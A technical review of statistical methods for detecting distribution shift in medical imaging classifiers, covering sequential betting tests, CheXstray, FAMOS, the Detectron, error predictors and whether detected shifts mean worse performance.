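If the stream has not changed, no classifier can predict the coin toss better than chance, so the gambler's expected money stays at one dollar. By Ville's inequality (1939), the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 dollars is then at most 1/20. A hospital that raises an alarm at 20 dollars can therefore check every day indefinitely, with a total chance of a false alarm of at most 5%.

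Once the classifier is trained, the guarantee requires few, if any, extra images. If the classifier is right 55% of the time and the gambler always stakes a tenth of the money, the logarithm of the money grows by 0.005 per image on average. Reaching 20 dollars takes about 600 images, half of them incoming. The ordinary C2ST needs about 620 held-out images for 80% power at the same accuracy. But the gambler gains nothing until the classifier has learned to detect the shift, and learning to detect one like the change in sex on retinal photographs could take tens of thousands of images.

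*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a betting method that doesn't require a domain classifier. Each new case is scored for how unusual it is, and its rank among the earlier scores gives a p-value. The method then multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + ε(p − 0.5), where ε can be −1, 0 or 1. With ε = −1, a p-value of 0.1 multiplies the money by 1.4 and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. Nine p-values of 0.1 in a row would turn one dollar into more than 20. The main test in *WATCH* needs labels because it targets prediction errors, but a companion test uses only the inputs and can run on unlabelled images.

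All these guarantees assume that the images are exchangeable when nothing has changed, and a hospital's weekends, winters and returning patients break that assumption. Over a long enough period, a betting test can also accumulate evidence about a harmless seasonal difference. There are two other costs in practice:

- The coin-toss version uses up a fresh reference image about every second round, so a manufacturer that keeps only 1,000 of them runs out after about 2,000 rounds.
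- The gambler can lose most of the money during a long quiet period and then has to win it back before a real shift raises an alarm. Restarting each year with one dollar solves this, but the 5% limit then applies to each year instead of to the whole life of the test.

### CheXstray and its successor

CheXstray combined several kinds of evidence in one score. It used PadChest images from 2013 as the reference set and those from 2014 as the test stream. Each day it compared the latest 30 days with the reference set on recorded data such as age, sex, view and manufacturer, on features from a variational autoencoder, and on the task classifier's scores. It used KS tests for numerical data and chi-squared tests for categorical data. The p-values were noisy, so CheXstray tracked the test statistics instead.

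The team then standardized each statistic by its usual variation in the reference period, weighted it by how closely it followed the classifier's performance, and summed the weighted values. To reduce the effect of changing batch sizes, it drew 2,500 images with replacement from each window 20 times and averaged the results. The average window had about 950 images, so the repeated draws smoothed the score but added no information.

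The team had no natural drift to study, so it created some. When side views entered a stream of frontal radiographs, the AUROC fell from above 0.9 to about 0.85 and the score dropped to about −4. When only side views remained, the AUROC was about 0.75 and the score about −8. Adding three children's radiographs for every ordinary one also lowered both the AUROC and the score. These shifts are extreme, and a hospital's software should catch side views from the recorded view position without any statistical test. The team doesn't report the score's false-alarm rate.

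Merkow and colleagues developed the MMC+ score from CheXstray, replacing the test statistics with distances, and set their alarm threshold before looking at data from the pandemic. None of the 234 daily windows before 10 March 2020 crossed it. This is limited evidence of a low false alarm rate, because the windows overlap and cover only about eight separate months, and most of them fell in the period that supplied the classifier's training data or the reference set. The team also tried KS and chi-squared tests with a Bonferroni correction, the default in a popular monitoring program. Like the MMD p-values, these often crossed the alarm line when the team saw no substantial shift.

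### FAMOS at two British hospital trusts

FAMOS, published in September 2026, ran two commercial chest X-ray products on stored images at two British National Health Service trusts, with 898 images at one and 564 at the other. Only summaries left each site. Some of the team work for Newton's Tree, which makes the platform.

To check the images themselves, FAMOS computed features with a pretrained network, reduced them to 27 components and calculated Hotelling's T² for each image. It flagged 78 of the 898 images at the first site, and the team found quality problems, such as poor positioning, in about 90% of those it reviewed. This method checks single images and does not test for shift. The threshold was set slightly above the 90th percentile of T² for the same images, so about 9% of them were almost certain to be flagged.

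The team monitored the products' outputs with a risk-adjusted CUSUM. A logistic regression first estimates the chance that the product will report a finding in each patient, given the patient's age and sex. The chart then accumulates evidence that the odds of a finding have doubled. If the expected chance is 10%, doubled odds would make it 18.2%, so a positive result adds ln(0.182/0.1), or 0.60, and a negative one subtracts 0.10. A second chart looks for a halving of the odds. The team used 5,000 simulated sequences to set limits that gave each chart about a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole study.

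Most findings were stable. The first product's charts raised alarms for three findings and the second product's for one. The team did not correct for the number of charts and says that some alarms may be due to chance. If each product reported 20 findings, there would be 80 charts and four expected false alarms.

The platform also deleted its raw data after 30 days. The second site's records were gone by the time the team wanted them, so the results for images and outputs cover only one site. A hospital that wants to investigate an alarm months later needs to keep its raw data longer.

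### One monitor for all sites or one for each

A company that serves several hospitals can pool their images or test each hospital separately. Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025), using a model that predicts from MRI scans whether chemotherapy will eliminate a breast tumour. They had 235 reference scores and 300 test scores from four sources, replaced some of the scores with artificial values, and applied a KS test to small windows. The table shows averages over 27 settings.

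| Monitor | Reference scores | Shifted windows detected | False-alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for all sites | All sites | 55% | 7% | 0.671 |
| One per site | All sites | 90% | 35% | 0.723 |
| One per site | That site's own | 86% | 14% | 0.774 |
| One per site | That site's first scores in use | 66% | 20% | 0.685 |
| One per site | Gradual move from all sites to that site | 82% | 21% | 0.743 |

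Rafael-Palou and colleagues conclude that monitoring each site separately is better, and it does achieve a higher F1. Pooling the scores dilutes a shift at one site, which explains the low detection rate in the first row. But F1 depends on how common shifts are, and in these simulations they took up 20% to 50% of each series. Shifts are much rarer in a hospital, so false alarms matter more. With a 14% false-alarm rate at each of four independent sites, at least one site would raise an alarm in 44% of periods without a shift, compared with 7% for the pooled monitor. A stricter threshold at each site would reduce these false alarms but lose some of the extra detections.

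Two of the four sources also had only 11 and 14 reference scores, and the results varied widely between simulations. The fourth row shows the risk of using a site's first weeks as its reference, because any problem present in those weeks becomes part of the standard.

### What hospitals do now

Few hospitals seem to run tests like these. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, interviewed 16 radiologists, ten in Europe and six in the United States, between April and June 2024. Ten of the 16 were not monitoring their AI, mostly because their projects were still at an early stage. The most common method was to compare the AI's results with radiologists' reports by hand after the fact. One radiologist used software to extract diagnoses from the reports. Automated statistical monitoring was rare. All 16 had shown an interest in AI, so ordinary departments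 probably monitored their AI even less.

The biggest obstacle was a lack of time and money. Some departments gave radiologists a button to mark whether they agreed with the AI, but one participant pointed out that people tend to click it for errors but not for normal results. Four participants thought that methods without labels could supplement other checks.

Some larger organizations go further. According to the FAMOS paper, the Mayo Clinic monitors use, failures, data drift and user feedback on daily, weekly and annual schedules with automated alerts. Stanford checks the integrity, performance and impact of its systems as part of its formal governance process, and the diagnostics company Unilabs tracks technical reliability and how readers interact with the AI. These brief descriptions include no false-alarm rates.

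Feng and colleagues propose that hospitals create AI quality units staffed by clinicians, statisticians and IT specialists. Some of the work would be simple, such as subscribing to internal mailing lists to learn of a new policy or scanner before a test detects the change.

### Judging an alarm

An expert group convened by the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) recommends judging drift by four features (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026, *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*).

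- Velocity is the speed and direction of the change. An abrupt drift may appear within days or weeks, a gradual one over five to ten years.
- Magnitude has no universal unit. It could be the fall in AUROC or the number of patients whose care would change.
- Cause may lie in the patients, the equipment, clinical practice or the labels.
- Impact covers patient safety, legal duties, fairness and the hospital's workload.

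The group wants manufacturers and hospitals to set thresholds in advance, one for a warning and a higher one for action. A sudden, large drift in a triage system might justify suspending it, while a slow, small drift in a screening tool might need only closer monitoring and a planned recalibration. The group's example of an abrupt change is a software update to mammography equipment that tripled the recall rate of an unchanged AI system. A p-value can't be used to measure the size of a shift against these thresholds, because it shrinks as the batch grows even when the shift stays the same size.

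Rotalinti and colleagues say that new regulatory guidance makes the manufacturer mainly responsible for monitoring after deployment. Regulators don't normally monitor the systems directly but enforce this duty through audits and surveillance requirements. In the United States, a manufacturer can agree with the FDA on a predetermined change control plan that sets out future modifications and how the manufacturer will validate them. It can then make those modifications without a new application.

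Hospitals do not always see the effects of the manufacturers' duty. One radiologist told Chow and colleagues that the vendor had not suggested a way to monitor its product or set up a channel for feedback. Another said the hardest part was getting agreement on which patient data the hospital could share.

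## Whether a detected shift means worse performance

An alarm from a two-sample test doesn't by itself show whether a classifier is making more mistakes, because the test uses no labels. Performance can fall while the images stay the same. At Trillium, the images changed during the pandemic, but the AUROC stayed nearly level.

### Identical images, different correct labels

Breast density is a case in which the correct label changed and the images didn't. Radiologists put each mammogram into one of four density categories under BI-RADS, the American College of Radiology's reporting standard. According to *How Does ACR BI-RADS® v2025 Change the Radiologist's Approach?*, the 2003 edition used the percentage of dense tissue, with the two densest categories beginning at 50%, and the 2013 edition dropped the percentages. A breast with less than half dense tissue can now belong in the second-densest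 category if the tissue lies where it could hide a small mass.

Suppose two hospitals receive the same 1,000 mammograms. Hospital A labels breasts "dense" or "not dense" by the 2003 rule, and hospital B by the 2013 rule. Both use the same classifier, trained on the 2003 rule. It is right on 900 mammograms at hospital A, an accuracy of 90%. The two rules disagree on 60 of those 900 and agree on all the others, so the classifier is right on only 840 at hospital B, an accuracy of 84%. Every pixel, feature and score is the same at both hospitals, so a test computed from them that raises an alarm at hospital B must also raise one at hospital A.

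*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that knowing the full reference distribution, including labels, and the exact distribution of the incoming images is not enough to determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on those images. Some assumption about the shift must also determine P(Y | X), the relation between image and label. Every method that claims to detect only harmful shift therefore depends on such an assumption, even if it is unstated.

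No single assumption covers all cases. Suppose, for simplicity, that images differ only in whether they show a hazy patch, and that the classifier flags every image with a patch. It still flags 86% of diseased images and 20% of healthy ones, so when 10% of patients are diseased, it flags 26.6% of images. In a new batch it flags 33.2%. The disease may have become more common while looking the same as before. Or patches may have become more common for another reason, with a patch carrying the same risk of disease as before.

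| | Reference set | Disease more common | Patches more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images flagged | 26.6% | 33.2% | 33.2% |
| Patients with the disease | 10% | 20% | 12% |
| Flagged images that show disease | 32% | 52% | 32% |
| Accuracy | 80.6% | 81.2% | 76.3% |

The two right-hand columns describe the same images in the same proportions, but accuracy rises slightly in one and falls by more than four points in the other. Garg and colleagues give a similar example with overlapping bell curves and conclude that a method that is right about one kind of shift must be wrong about the other. A hospital needs information beyond the images, such as the share of positive laboratory tests.

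Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020), in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, argue that differences in labels are a main reason chest radiograph classifiers do badly at other institutions. They trained classifiers on four public collections totaling more than 200,000 radiographs and tested each classifier on the other collections. Predictions of enlarged hearts, edema and fluid around the lungs transferred well. Pneumonia predictions transferred badly to and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection. For "infiltration", a vague term for a cloudy area in the lung, the results for the NIH collection and PadChest were inverted.

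The best evidence comes from NIH images that other teams relabelled. Agreement with the original positive labels was generally poor, and for pneumonia the F1 score between old and new labels was only 10%. Two of the later relabellings agreed better with each other, at 73% for lung opacity. The images were the same, so all of the disagreement comes from the labels. But some of it comes from errors in the original automatic labelling, and a hospital that measures performance against such labels would count those errors against the classifier.

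Cohen and colleagues argue only indirectly for their wider claim that labels matter more than images. They reason that a shift in the images alone would not leave more than half of the findings unharmed. But a different machine could plausibly make a faint sign like early pneumonia harder to recognize without doing the same to a large heart.

### When the image-label relation stays fixed

If P(Y | X) has not changed, each image x has a fixed chance r(x) that the classifier gets it wrong. The error rate is the average of r(x) over the incoming images, so the change in the error rate is

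Σ [P_new(x) − P_ref(x)] × r(x)

A shift lowers performance only if it moves images from regions where r(x) is low to regions where it is high. If r(x) were the same everywhere, no shift of any size could change the error rate. A two-sample test could give the same alarm for a batch made up entirely of adequate retinal photographs, which would lower the grading model's accuracy, and for one made up entirely of excellent photographs, which would raise it.

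When the relation changes as well, the total splits into two parts. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) gives the standard formula:

E₁[ℓ] − E₀[ℓ] = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀]

ℓ is the loss, such as 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. Z₀ is the expected loss on an image under the old relation between image and label, and Z₁ is the expected loss under the new one. E₀ averages over the reference images and E₁ over the incoming ones. Suppose a clinic sends only adequate retinal photographs, which lowers accuracy by three points, and its doctors also grade the disease on a slightly stricter scale, which lowers accuracy by four more. A test on the images can detect only the change in the photographs, which accounts for three of the seven points.

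Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, point out a difficulty with this split. If a type of image never occurred in the reference period, nobody can say how often the classifier would have been wrong on it then. They therefore compare the old and new relations only on images that are common in both sets, and divide the loss of performance into three parts:

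- The incoming batch has more of the hard images that were already common in the reference set.
- The relation between image and label has changed, measured on the shared images.
- The classifier does badly on images that were rare or absent in the reference set.

A domain classifier, the same kind of model that a C2ST trains, identifies the shared images. Suppose the two sets are equally large and the classifier gives an image a probability π of being an incoming one. The image gets the weight π if it is a reference image and 1 − π if it is an incoming one. An incoming image that the classifier recognizes with certainty therefore gets zero weight, while an image with π = 0.5 gets the same weight whichever set it came from.

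Each part has its own remedy. Reweighting the old training images can help with the first, a changed relation between images and labels usually requires new labels, and rare images require more examples of their kind. But the method needs labels from the new setting to measure performance there. A hospital can therefore use it to explain a loss it has already measured, but not to estimate the loss from an alarm alone.

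### A change the classifier ignores

Even if the relation between image and disease stays the same, a test may detect a change that doesn't affect the diagnosis. Suppose a network reduces each image to three numbers and computes the probability of disease from the first alone. If the second number is higher by 4 in the incoming images than in the reference images, and the other two are unchanged, a test on all three numbers may detect a shift even though the predicted probabilities are the same.

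| Reference image | Incoming image | Probability of disease, both images |
|---|---|---|
| (−2, 1, 3) | (−2, 5, 3) | 0.12 |
| (−1, 2, 1) | (−1, 6, 1) | 0.27 |
| (0, 3, 2) | (0, 7, 2) | 0.50 |
| (2, 4, 2) | (2, 8, 2) | 0.88 |

An MMD test on the second number compares 1, 2, 3 and 4 with 5, 6, 7 and 8, the brightness scores from the earlier worked example, so the p-value is again 0.029 and the test raises an alarm. A test on the probabilities compares two identical lists and gives a p-value of 1. If the patients have the same diagnoses in both sets, accuracy, AUROC and every other performance measure are also unchanged.

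In a real network, the last layer usually mixes all the features. It computes z = Wh + b, where h is the list of features, W is a matrix of weights, b is a list of constants and z is the list of outputs, or logits, which the network converts into probabilities. Adding a change δ to the features leaves the outputs unchanged whenever Wδ = 0. For example, if an output is the sum of the first two features, raising one by 2 and lowering the other by 2 does not change it. In a network with 1,024 features and five independent outputs, the changes that have no effect on the outputs form a space of 1,019 dimensions.

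Anyone can construct such a change. Take any direction v and subtract the part that the outputs respond to:

v_null = v − Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹Wv

If the output is the sum of the first two of three features, W is (1, 1, 0). For v = (4, 0, 0), the formula gives (2, −2, 0), so the output is zero.

A change that the classifier ignores can still be harmful. Suppose the second number in the table measured haze from a disease that was absent when the network was trained. If more patients had that disease, the second number would rise but the probabilities would stay the same, and the classifier would miss those patients. An output-based test would not detect the change, although sensitivity had fallen. The change is harmless only if the correct labels don't depend on the ignored feature either.

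### Thirty alterations of the same radiographs

In an October 2026 study, Badea and colleagues measured how closely shift alarms correspond to worse performance. They used two public chest radiograph classifiers without changing them, one trained on the CheXpert collection and the other on MIMIC-CXR. Both are DenseNet-121 networks with 1,024 features and 18 outputs. The researchers took test images from ChestMNIST, a compact version of the NIH collection, and measured performance on five findings: collapsed lung tissue, an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material) and edema.

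The team altered the images in ten ways, each at three strengths. These included more brightness or contrast, noise, blur, lower resolution, rotation by 3, 7 or 12 degrees, and a blank area covering 5%, 10% or 20% of the image. With two classifiers, the 30 conditions gave 60 tests. Each test compared 200 unaltered reference images with 200 altered ones, using 999 random shuffles.

Both tests used MMD with random Fourier features. The feature-based test ran on 64 principal components of the 1,024 features, and the output-based test ran on the logits for the five findings. The output-based test was therefore a joint test, unlike the separate KS tests that other studies used.

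The feature-based test raised an alarm 97% of the time and the output-based test 52% of the time. On unaltered images, both had false-alarm rates of about 5% to 7%, so excess false alarms can't explain the difference. The difference remained at a stricter significance level of 1%, where the alarm rates were 90% and 42%.

The team then built a change in the features that could not affect any output. They found the direction in which the reference features varied most, removed the part that affected any of the 18 outputs, and added the remainder to the features of every image, at three strengths for each classifier. The outputs moved by less than 10⁻¹³, which is rounding error, and the Brier score was the same to nine decimal places. The feature-based test raised an alarm all six times, and the output-based test never did.

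A second pair of classifiers, built on two other kinds of network (ConvNeXtV2-Atto and MobileViT-XS), gave similar results. The team trained new last layers for them on the ChestMNIST training images.

| Classifiers | Test | Alarms on altered images | Alarms on output-preserving changes | Alarms on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair | Features | 58 of 60 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 60 |
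| | Outputs | 31 of 60 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 60 |
| Second pair | Features | 57 of 60 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 60 |
| | Outputs | 36 of 60 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 60 |

In the second pair, the Brier score worsened by a median of only 0.0006 for one classifier and 0.0004 for the other across the 30 conditions. The feature-based test raised an alarm in nearly every condition, so most of its alarms accompanied a change too small to matter.

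The six-out-of-six result proves that a test can correctly detect a shift that doesn't affect performance. It doesn't show how often this happens, because the team chose a direction that the 64 components captured. When they chose an output-preserving direction outside those components, the feature-based test raised no alarm in six attempts.

For the altered images, the change in the features is a better guide. In a typical condition, about 87% of the squared change in the original pair's features lay in directions that don't affect the five outputs. The other 13% is still about 26 to 28 times the share expected from a change in a random direction. Blurring or brightening a radiograph therefore affects the outputs, but most of the change that a feature-based test can detect does not.

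The opposite experiment deliberately shifted the outputs by adding the same constant to the logits for all five findings. In the original pair, the output-based test detected three of six such changes and the feature-based test detected five. In the second pair, the output-based test detected four and the feature-based test detected none, so neither test is always more sensitive than the other. Because an output-based test on 200 images can miss a deliberate change in the outputs, the lack of an alarm is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

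Seven of the 18 outputs, including those for emphysema, nodules and masses, had weights so close to zero that they gave the same value for every image. No shift could cause an alarm on these outputs, but each would still count in a Bonferroni correction.

### Which signals predicted harm

A shift alarm is only a yes-or-no answer, but a hospital would rather know how much worse its classifier has become. Badea and colleagues tested how well nine unlabelled signals predicted the harm from each alteration. For each signal, they fitted a line relating it to the measured harm, using nine of the ten kinds of alteration and one of the original classifiers. They then predicted the harm from the tenth kind for the other classifier, and repeated this for every combination. The baseline prediction was the average harm from the nine kinds used for fitting.

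The main measure of harm was the increase in the Brier score from 0.056, its value on unaltered images. The baseline's estimates of this increase were off by 0.0148 on average. Estimates from the best signal, the shift in the mean predicted probability, were off by 0.0068, less than half as much. The shift in the mean logit and MMD on the probabilities also beat the baseline after correction for multiple comparisons. MMD on the features did not, and its error was 0.0164.

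The ranking changed for other measures. The table gives each signal's prediction error divided by the baseline's, so a value below 1 is an improvement.

| Signal | Brier score | AUROC | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in mean probability | 0.46 | 1.63 | 1.74 |
| Shift in mean logit | 0.71 | 0.93 | 1.09 |
| MMD on probabilities | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| MMD on features | 1.11 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Shift in mean pixel values | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

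The mean probability was the best predictor for the Brier score and the worst for AUROC, for which feature MMD had the lowest error. Simple algebra explains much of this. If an alteration raises every predicted probability by d and the labels stay the same, the Brier score changes by

d² + 2d × (mean probability − share of diseased images)

For a well-calibrated classifier the second term is zero, so a rise of 0.10 worsens the Brier score by 0.01. The AUROC doesn't change, because the images keep their order. Blur could instead lower the scores of some diseased images and raise those of some healthy ones, leaving the mean score unchanged while reducing the AUROC.

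The mean probability was useful for ordering the conditions from mild to severe on all five measures that the team examined, but it did not predict the size of the loss in AUROC and F1. The alterations reduced calibration error in 22 of the 60 cases.

Badea and colleagues conclude that no signal is best for every measure. In their results, MMD on the probabilities seems to be a compromise, because it beat the baseline on all five measures and came within a few percent of feature MMD on AUROC. But they planned only the Brier comparison in advance, so the AUROC and F1 results are exploratory. For the second pair of classifiers, feature MMD also beat the baseline on the Brier score, with a ratio of 0.59, though the mean probability was again best, at 0.40.

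Other features of the study also limit how far a hospital can rely on these rankings. The team had set a minimum AUROC of 0.75, averaged over the five findings, but the original classifiers reached only 0.73 and 0.71 on the full test set. The protocol didn't cover what to do if both failed, so the team kept them and narrowed its claims. The second pair reached 0.77, but it used the same patients and alterations, and the team added it only after the main analysis.

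The shifts were also artificial. The altered and unaltered images showed the same patients with the same labels, so the study couldn't measure harm from a new disease, a change in prevalence or a different labelling rule. The labels came from the NIH collection, in which other teams had disputed many of the positive findings. The 30 conditions covered only ten kinds of alteration, so a real scanner change could easily fall outside them.

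### Two tissue scanners and one loss

In a similar but natural example, the tissue model that Guan and Zhou studied lost accuracy at only one of the two hospitals with unfamiliar scanners. This vision-language model classifies an image by comparing it with short text descriptions of tumour and normal tissue, and it had never trained on images from this collection.

| | Hospital with Hamamatsu scanner | Hospital with Philips scanner |
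|---|---|---|
| MMD, relative to ordinary batches | about 25 times | about 25 times |
| Mahalanobis distance, relative to ordinary batches | about 130 times | about 270 times |
| Change in AUROC | −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.05 |
| Change in confidence index | −0.05 to −0.06 | +0.09 to +0.12 |

MMD was about equally large at both hospitals. The Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much each feature normally varies, was twice as large at the hospital where the model improved slightly as at the other. Someone ranking alarms by this distance would therefore have investigated the wrong scanner first.

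The confidence index is twice the average distance of the predicted probability from 0.5. A prediction of 0.8 contributes 0.6 to the average, and one of 0.47 contributes 0.06. At the Hamamatsu site, predictions for both tumour and normal patches clustered near 0.5, so the index fell along with the AUROC.

Guan and Zhou recommend the index as a complement to tests on the images. The evidence for it is thin because the 20 batches from each hospital are repeated draws from the same slides, so there are only two independent comparisons. A classifier can also become less accurate while becoming more confident. If an unusual stain made the model give every patch a tumour probability of 0.95, the index would be 0.9, close to its maximum, but half of the answers would be wrong in a batch with equal numbers of tumour and normal patches.

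### Comparison with a labelled audit

The obvious alternative is to label a sample and count the mistakes, but small losses take many labels to confirm. Suppose the retinal model's accuracy falls from 0.87 to 0.84, as it would in a clinic that sent only adequate photographs. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power and a known baseline, the number of labelled photographs needed is

n = [(1.645 √(0.87 × 0.13) + 0.842 √(0.84 × 0.16)) / 0.03]² ≈ 825

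If the hospital also has to estimate the earlier accuracy, it needs about 1,700 labels from each period.

In the simulations by Koch and colleagues, the C2ST needed 1,100 incoming photographs to detect the same change in quality 81% of the time, more than the audit needs. In their preprint, a little over 400 photographs gave a detection rate of 72%. That is about half the audit's number, not counting the validation photographs, for slightly less power. The test therefore has a modest advantage in the number of photographs and a very large one in cost, since none of them needs a diagnosis.

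This advantage remains when the shift is milder. If the share of adequate photographs rises only from 40% to 60%, accuracy falls by one point instead of three, and the audit needs about 7,100 labels, nearly nine times as many. Under the dilution rule, the sample for an MMD test must grow by the same factor, though a C2ST may need a larger increase.

But the audit shows whether the model's performance has become worse, which is what matters to patients. It also works when the labelling rule has changed, provided that the auditors apply the new rule. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, make the audit continuous. Their method tracks the model's error rate as labels arrive, possibly late, and raises an alarm only when performance has become significantly worse than on the training data.

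An alarm can also reduce the number of images that need labelling for the audit. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling only the images that the domain classifier assigns most confidently to the new batch. If the task classifier is often wrong on those, the shift is probably harmful.

Suppose one photograph in five comes from a new camera, and the retinal model is right on 70% of those and 87% of the rest. Overall accuracy falls to 83.6%, and confirming the loss by auditing randomly chosen photographs takes about 650 labels. If the domain classifier could pick out the new camera's photographs perfectly, about 30 labels would be enough.

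A real domain classifier will select images less cleanly. It may also select photographs that are unusual in other ways and would have been hard to grade in any period, so the hospital should compare them with reference photographs of similar difficulty. The measured loss in performance applies only to the selected images, and the hospital has to multiply it by their share of the batch to find the effect on all its patients. If doctors have changed how they label ordinary-looking images, the domain classifier cannot detect the change, so the hospital should always label some images chosen at random.

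## Methods that try to detect only harmful shift

Two-sample tests also respond to changes that don't affect the classifier, so a hospital that pays for labels after every alarm will often learn that nothing is wrong. Several teams have tried to address this with methods that look for classifier errors instead of any change in the images. These methods don't use labels for the incoming batch. Because images alone are not enough to establish performance, each method relies on an assumption in place of the missing labels and can fail when that assumption doesn't hold.

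### Training rival classifiers

Ginsberg and colleagues call their test the Detectron. It starts from the fact that several classifiers can fit the same reference data equally well. If all of them give the same answer for an incoming image, the reference data more or less determine that answer. If they give different answers, the deployed classifier's answer is partly a matter of luck and may well be wrong. The Detectron therefore tries to produce a classifier that matches the deployed one on reference images but contradicts it on incoming ones:

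1. Copy the deployed classifier and continue training the copy on the original labelled images.
2. Mix in the incoming images and train the copy to contradict the deployed classifier on them. With two classes, this means training on the opposite of each prediction.
3. Stop if the copy's performance on held-out reference images falls by more than 5%.
4. Set aside the incoming images on which the copy now disagrees, and train another copy on the rest, up to five copies in all.
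5. Compute the share of incoming images that at least one copy contradicts.

In a batch of 50, each incoming image has a training weight of 1/51, so contradicting the deployed classifier on all 50 counts slightly less than classifying one more reference image correctly. The copy should therefore contradict the classifier only where it can do so without misclassifying more reference images.

A large network can eventually learn to disagree with the deployed classifier on any small set of images, so a high disagreement rate is weak evidence of harmful shift by itself. Ginsberg and colleagues therefore run the same procedure on 100 batches of unseen reference images and raise an alarm only if the incoming batch's rate is higher than in 95% of them. Because the reference batches go through identical training, the test can use every incoming image both for training and for the statistic. A second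 version uses a KS test to compare the entropy of the averaged predictions on incoming and reference images. This entropy is high when the copies and the deployed classifier disagree or are unsure.

The medical images in the experiments were the Camelyon17 tissue patches. The classifier was trained on patches from three hospitals, and the incoming patches came from another hospital with different equipment.

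| Test | 10 patches | 20 patches | 50 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron, disagreement | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Detectron, entropy | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MMD with a deep kernel | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Output-based KS tests | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| C2ST | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

The shift was harmful, since the classifier's accuracy fell from 93% to 81%, and it was also easy to see. The images in CIFAR-10.1 look almost the same as the originals, but accuracy fell from 87% to 77%. The entropy version detected this shift 35% of the time with 10 images and 92% of the time with 50.

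### Disagreement without error

The Detectron's 5% false-alarm rate applies only when the distribution hasn't changed at all, so it doesn't limit how often the test flags harmless shifts. All three datasets in the experiments contained harmful shifts, so the results show that the test is sensitive but not whether it ignores harmless shifts.

Ignoring harmless change depends on an assumption, that rivals can contradict the deployed classifier only where it is unreliable. Ginsberg and colleagues give some reason to expect this. They trained a network on digits rotated by 0 to 80 degrees and found it almost equally accurate from −5 to 85 degrees, so a network can be reliable slightly beyond its training data. Rivals trained in the same way would presumably learn the same tolerance. But the assumption can fail in several ways:

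- A very flexible network can find a rival that fits the reference data and contradicts correct answers on the new images. The alarm is then about a harmless shift.
- An overly simple model may leave no room for rivals. If the true boundary between two classes is curved and the classifier can only draw straight lines, all the rivals may make the same mistakes, and the test stays silent.
- Like any test on unlabelled images, the Detectron can't detect a change in the labelling rule.

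Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, tested the Detectron on tabular data from a US health survey, with a mixture of harmful and harmless shifts. With 2,000 or more cases, it detected 96% to 98% of the harmful shifts, but about 60% of its alarms were false. Only about 40% of the simulated shifts met the team's criterion for harm, so a test that always raised an alarm would have performed about as well. The Detectron also raised 1,126 alarms on 1,700 batches of 100 cases that contained no shift, where a properly calibrated test would have raised about 85. The experimental setup probably disrupted its calibration, and the team was comparing it with a method of its own. The results are a reason for caution about the Detectron, but they don't provide a reliable false-alarm rate for images.

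The Detectron also needs the original training images, their labels and the training procedure. A hospital using a commercial product has none of these, so in practice only the manufacturer could run the test.

### Predicting which images the classifier gets wrong

Amoukou and colleagues' own method trains a second model, the error predictor, to estimate from each input how wrong the classifier is likely to be. This can be easier than making the diagnosis, because the predictor only has to recognize the kinds of cases on which the classifier does badly. Its estimates are still rough, so a calibration step reduces them to a yes-or-no flag:

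1. Set aside labelled reference images that the classifier has not trained on, and train the error predictor on half of them.
2. On the other half, choose two cut-offs. Images whose true error lies above the first count as high-error, and the software flags images whose predicted error lies above the second. Among the pairs of cut-offs that keep false flags to at most 20% of all flags, take the pair that catches the most high-error images.
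3. In use, track the share of incoming images that the software flags, and subtract the share of false flags measured in step 2.
4. Raise an alarm when the result exceeds the share of high-error images in the reference set, with margins for sampling error that remain valid however often the hospital checks.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 reference images are high-error, and the software flags 80 of them along with 20 others. If it later flags 160 images per 1,000 and at most 20 of those are false positives, then at least 140 are high-error, compared with 100 in the reference set.

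In place of labels, the method relies on the assumption that false flags don't become more common. If a new X-ray detector made harmless images look like those the predictor associates with errors, false flags could rise from 20 to 80 per 1,000 images. The 160 flagged images would still include only the usual 80 with high error, so the alarm would be false. In Amoukou and colleagues' tabular experiments, the assumption held about half the time. In the other half, the excess in false flags was small, often less than one percentage point.

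A weak error predictor mainly makes the test less sensitive. The predictors in these experiments explained less than 30% of the variation in error, and after calibration they caught between 40% and 90% of the high-error cases. A predictor that catches 40% would correctly flag only 40 of the 100 high-error images in the example. The number correctly flagged would have to pass 100 before an alarm, so high-error images would have to become two and a half times as common. Amoukou and colleagues therefore added a second version, which compares the share of images correctly flagged with its earlier value, equivalent to 40 images in this example. This version is much more sensitive, but its guarantee covers only the high-error images that the predictor can recognize.

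Even the second version needs more data when the predictor is weak. Suppose high-error images double from 10% to 20% of the stream and a fifth of the reference flags are false. An ordinary one-time test with 80% power and a known baseline needs about 90 images to detect the rise if the predictor catches 90% of high-error images, and about 225 if it catches 40%. Checking continuously would take more images.

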